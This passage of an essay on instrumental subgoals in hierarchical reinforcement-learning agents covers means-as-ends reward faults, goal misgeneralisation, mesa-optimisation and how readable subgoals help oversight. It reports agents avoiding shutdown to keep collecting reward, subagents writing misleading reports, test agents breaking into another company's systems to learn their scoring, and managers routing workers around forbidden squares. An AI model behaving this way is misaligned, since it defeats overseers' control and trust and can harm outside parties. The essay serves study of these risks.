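For the worker, the same subgoal is a final goal. The worker's reward doesn't depend on why the manager chose the target, so the worker keeps heading there even if the target has become useless.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly an agent can behave if it is rewarded for a means to an end. Its example has three states. The agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an instrumental state with reward −1 to reach a terminal state with reward M, and then returns to the common state. It can also stay in the instrumental state indefinitely.

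Suppose M is 20 and the agent needs 98 steps on average to leave the common state. A full cycle then takes 100 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step, which is the best possible result.

Suppose a faulty reward function gives +1 for the instrumental state, a twentieth of the reward for the terminal state. The cycle then averages 0.21 per step, but staying in the instrumental state gives 1 per step. An agent that maximises the faulty reward therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

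Marklund and colleagues describe the fault as a mixture of the true reward r and the value function V:

faulty reward = (1 − β)r + βV

They prove that if β stays above some fixed level, however small, the agent ends up with the worst policy when M is large enough and the wait is long enough. With the numbers above, β = 0.07 is enough. This happens because a square's value includes rewards the agent has not yet received. In the five-square corridor, the values of squares 1 to 4 add up to about 3.4, although the whole walk earns a single reward of 1. An agent that treats value as reward gets credit repeatedly for the same future success, and it can keep collecting value without ever succeeding.

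The result depends on high-reward states being hard to revisit and on there being useful but low-reward states that are easy to revisit. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be much more general.

They also explain how such a fault could arise unintentionally. Many systems learn a reward function from people's choices between short recordings of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people compare only the rewards within each recording, but people also care about where it leaves the agent. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to stay healthy. If people judge single steps this way, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward is the value function plus a constant.

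In one experiment, an agent with a learned reward function played Montezuma's Revenge. It climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there, because the learned function gave high reward for being on the ladder.

FuN's directions in the same game also pointed towards a ladder, but its manager could set a new direction once the agent got there, which ended the worker's reward for heading to the ladder. A hierarchy can therefore train a worker to treat means as ends without the whole agent getting stuck, provided the manager changes the direction in time. It seems fair to call the ladder a final goal for the worker and a candidate instrumental subgoal for the manager and worker together.

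The keys-and-chests agent got stuck in a different way, since its reward function correctly rewarded only opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to pursue keys partly because they gave it more frequent feedback. It occasionally tried to collect the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. With no manager to give it another goal, it then spent the rest of the episode on this instead of opening the remaining chests.

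### Survival, resources and convergence

HIRO's subgoals describe the position of the ant's body and joints, so none of them can mean "stay switched on" or "collect more fuel". Reaching one could still help the ant do either. If the ant had a battery and the maze had a charger, the manager could learn to send the ant there by setting the charger's coordinates as a subgoal.

HIRO's test tasks contain no charger or off switch, so they can't show whether its manager would learn to recharge or avoid being switched off. The managers that did deal with food, shelter or materials were helped by rewards, which came from the game itself in Crafter and from a list the researchers wrote in NetHack. None of these experiments shows a manager discovering for itself that survival or resources would help it reach another goal.

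A subgoal that helps with one task may be useless for others, as the ladder is to a player who doesn't want the key. To test for convergence, an engineer would have to give a manager many final goals and count how often the same subgoal comes up. HIQL's manager would suit this test because it accepts any goal in the maze. A central junction would probably come up often, like H on the seven-place map. That would count as convergence, but only over a narrow range of final goals, all places in the same maze.

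Survival could also become a goal without being useful for anything else. Marklund and colleagues imagine people who want an agent to shut itself down, but whose reward function mistakenly gives a small reward for steps towards shutdown. The agent may then stay on to keep collecting these rewards. This thought experiment shows that an agent avoiding shutdown isn't necessarily doing so for the reason given by the instrumental convergence argument. A correction that works for an agent with a bad final goal, such as making it less certain of its objective, might not work for one rewarded directly for behaviour that keeps it running.

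### Instrumental behaviour with no goal input

The arguments so far concern the goal input, but the presence or absence of one is a poor guide to whether a system has instrumental subgoals. The Sokoban network has no goal input, yet it plans routes and acts on them. Nachum and colleagues' flat agents benefited from goal inputs even when these were picked at random.

A worker could learn intermediate aims of its own in training, as the Sokoban network did, and the manager's messages wouldn't show them. This removes most of the reassurance in the case against calling these goals instrumental subgoals, because a goal space that can't express survival is a safeguard only if everything the system pursues has to be expressed in it.

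The case that these subgoals correspond to the ones alignment arguments describe is weakened less, because the manager's subgoals may still be instrumental. But they may not be the only instrumental subgoals in the system, or the ones that matter most for safety.

### Do instrumental goals come with restraint?

Most of the alignment literature treats instrumental subgoals as a source of danger. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that these subgoals also have something worth copying.

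Suppose a baker's only final goal is to bake one chocolate cake. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. Getting cocoa powder is only a means to the cake, so it matters how the baker gets it. A baker who smashes the eggs while rushing to the shop has the cocoa but can't bake the cake. An instrumental goal therefore includes an implicit constraint that pursuing it shouldn't make the rest of the plan much harder.

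A chef who wants a restaurant to do well doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, and shares the kitchen with others. So while making the cake, the chef should also avoid breaking tools or wasting ingredients, and should put the eggs back where the others can find them. Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction and not getting in the way of the people in charge.

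The example also reverses the usual lesson about convergence. Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost any dish. A chef whose final goal was this one cake might seize them all, but one baking it for the restaurant's sake would leave them free for colleagues and might even clean an extra counter.

Their boldest suggestion is to drop the final goal. If the same few things are useful for most goals, an agent could avoid getting in the way of most other agents, whatever they want, by not interfering with those things. They propose deriving the unstated constraints mathematically for simple optimisation problems, and training systems to solve problems alongside many copies of themselves.

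One commenter objected that the chefs cooperate because they want the same thing. Two agents that know they share a final goal will coordinate, so the example may not show anything special about instrumental goals. The commenter also expected an agent with only instrumental goals to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these help with nearly everything, and saw no reason for it to respect agents with other final goals. Such an agent might maintain its resources but keep others from using them.

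A defender of the essay replied that this objection was about subagents, whereas the essay's idea was about subgoals. On this view, each subgoal is an optimisation problem with constraints that protect the other subgoals. If roughly the same constraints turn up for many final goals, an agent could obey them without having a final goal. It might still build many batteries, but only in ways that left other plans intact and made the batteries available for them. The defender admits that this is still a "hand-wavy mental picture".

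Another comment in the thread distinguishes two ways to protect a plan. An agent can check every action against its final goal, or it can make only local, reversible changes, which doesn't require a final goal. The second way is closer to what the essay's argument requires, though nobody in the exchange shows that such restrictions would protect people and still allow useful work.

A third suggestion was to give everything a price, so that each subgoal is charged for the iron ore or robot time it uses. Someone replied that stable prices may not exist when a thing's value to one user depends on whether others have it.

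Hierarchical systems give a rough test of whether a policy pursuing a subgoal naturally avoids interfering with the larger task, and in HIRO it doesn't. In Ant Push, the worker earns reward only for approaching its target, so its reward doesn't discourage jamming the block on the way there. The manager's task requires the block to stay movable, but the target coordinates don't encode that requirement.

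Designers who want the worker to take account of the wider plan have to provide for it, as FuN does by giving the worker a share of the task reward and Chain-of-Goals does by keeping the final goal available. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is about minds that understand why they have a subgoal, so HIRO doesn't refute it. But HIRO does suggest that when a task is split into subgoals, the worker won't show that restraint unless it is also given the reasons for its subgoal.

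In a separate forum discussion, one commenter locates instrumental goals in the structure of the environment. For example, a robot in a building might move quickly between squares in the same room and slowly between rooms. While it stays in one room, its policy settles into a pattern of how often it visits each square, and this pattern affects which room it enters next. Choosing a pattern therefore works like choosing an action at the level of the building. Spending most of its time near the east door would be an instrumental goal.

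The idea resembles Dayan and Hinton's maze, with its nested regions. The commenter expects that in suitable environments of this kind, planning would take far less computation than the total number of states suggests, but gives no proof. The commenter also sees no need for a separate proof that the algorithm picks "aligned" goals. In this model, wrecking the east door would be a bad move at the level of the building. The restraint comes from the higher level's choice, much as it would have to in HIRO.

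### Whether a policy pursues the goal it receives

So far we have assumed that the worker pursues its subgoal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set a demanding standard for this. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap doesn't meet this standard, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to keep water in the bottle.

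Training can produce a network that reaches goals without running a search. If the network does run its own search, it is a mesa-optimiser. Its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to compare options, while the base objective is the criterion used to train it, such as expected return.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that "mesa-optimiser" doesn't mean a subagent, so the worker isn't one just because it serves the manager. Engineers set up the worker on purpose, and a learning algorithm trains both levels. Either level would be a mesa-optimiser only if it ran its own search. HIRO's worker turns a state and a subgoal into joint forces in one pass through a network, and it may contain nothing that compares options. The Sokoban network is a better candidate because it compares routes.

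If a goal-conditioned policy did search, its mesa-objective might be the goal input, and then it would pursue the goal it receives in a strong sense. The mesa-objective might instead be something that happened to match the goal in training. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might head for the doors or for anything red. Both objectives earned the same reward in training, so the rewards don't determine which one it would pursue.

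Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Its training gave no evidence of whether colour or shape mattered. They note that goal misgeneralisation can happen without mesa-optimisation and that their work doesn't test for mesa-optimisation.

A goal image could be ambiguous in the same way. When goals vary in training, a policy that ignores its goal input performs worse, but a policy that uses the input can still learn the wrong feature of the image if that feature always matches the right one.

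"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" examined two parts of the CoinRun agent separately: the critic, which estimates values, and the actor, which uses these estimates to learn which actions to choose. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, with the highest when the agent was touching the end wall. Adding or removing the coin made no noticeable difference.

The researchers then made that wall permeable. The actor went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, whereas an actor that shared the critic's preference would have stopped there or come back. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an engineer who relied on the critic's values would have predicted the wrong behaviour. HIQL's policies also learn from a value network, and they need not share its preferences in unfamiliar situations either.

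Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it was pursuing some reward function or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, their method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The method judges only behaviour, so it can't show whether the policy performs an internal search, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

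*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the best average result with training to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible result in a given level.

Suppose the coin is worth 10 and lies away from the right-hand end in 1% of training levels. A policy that always runs right and misses those coins averages 9.9, while a policy that always fetches the coin averages 10. Training that gets within 1% of the best average could produce either policy. Training that comes close to the smallest worst-case regret rules out the policy that always runs right, because that policy has a regret of 10 in the levels where it misses the coin, while the policy that fetches the coin has no regret in any level.

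The paper proves that approximately maximising average return allows goal misgeneralisation and that minimising worst-case regret does not. In grid-world tests, training on randomly varied levels produced goal misgeneralisation. Existing methods that choose training levels by their estimated regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret. These methods can help only if training can generate levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. In CoinRun, a few such levels greatly improved the results of ordinary training.

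Ngo and colleagues point out that if an agent plans with a biased estimate of reward, a better model of the environment lets it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Similarly, if the manager in a hierarchical agent chooses bad subgoals, a better worker should reach more of them.

### How much a readable subgoal helps with oversight

Engineers can log a manager's subgoals, although FuN's directions and HIQL's codes are harder to interpret than HIRO's coordinates or Director's images. Someone watching Director's images could see that the manager was sending the robot towards a dangerous area and intervene before the robot got there.

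A subgoal is a less reliable guide to the route the worker takes. If an engineer forbids the manager to choose square 3 of the corridor, the manager can still ask for square 4 from square 2, and the worker will walk through square 3. The problem could be worse where subgoals work as commands. HIRO's relabelling picks the subgoal that best reproduces a stretch of behaviour, so a manager barred from choosing a place might learn another subgoal that takes the worker there. It would be worth comparing each subgoal with the place the worker reached, since frequent mismatches would show that the coordinates don't reliably indicate where the worker will go.

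FuN blocks the worker's gradients from reaching the manager to guard against this loss of meaning. Hiding the task reward from the worker, as Director does, should also help, because a worker rewarded for the task can depart from the subgoal that the overseer is reading. However, hiding the reward somewhat reduced Director's performance on standard tasks.

A readable subgoal therefore seems most useful for catching bad plans. It is much weaker evidence that the system has no other aims, because it need not show why the manager chose it or what the worker has learned to pursue by itself. Engineers may also abandon readable subgoals even for a small gain, since SAW's flat policy, which produces none, matched or beat HIQL on most tasks.

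### Agents whose goals arrive as text

A language-model agent receives its goal in words, and a main agent can write subgoals for other agents the same way. This removes the limit on what a subgoal can express, so "keep the server running" and "find more computing power" are as easy to write as "compare these suppliers". People can read these subgoals without a decoder, but the agent may not do what the text asks or report accurately on what it did. Some subagents in Wu and colleagues' web-search system still wrote misleading reports after training.

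The distinction between the goal a system is given and the goal it learns also applies to language models. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, gave competent answers to questions its developers hadn't meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Ngo and colleagues relay a conjecture that this happened because the model had learned the wrong goal, not because its reward was badly specified.

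The evidence on whether agents with text goals seek power or resources is mixed. In safety tests of Zarov and colleagues' team of language models, no agent took control from humans. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them.

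Knowing the scoring rule would help with almost any graded task, so it is a good candidate for a convergent instrumental subgoal. But training can turn a useful means into something an agent pursues whether or not it helps, as it did with the keys. One way to tell the difference would be to give agents the scoring rule at the start and see whether they still look for it.
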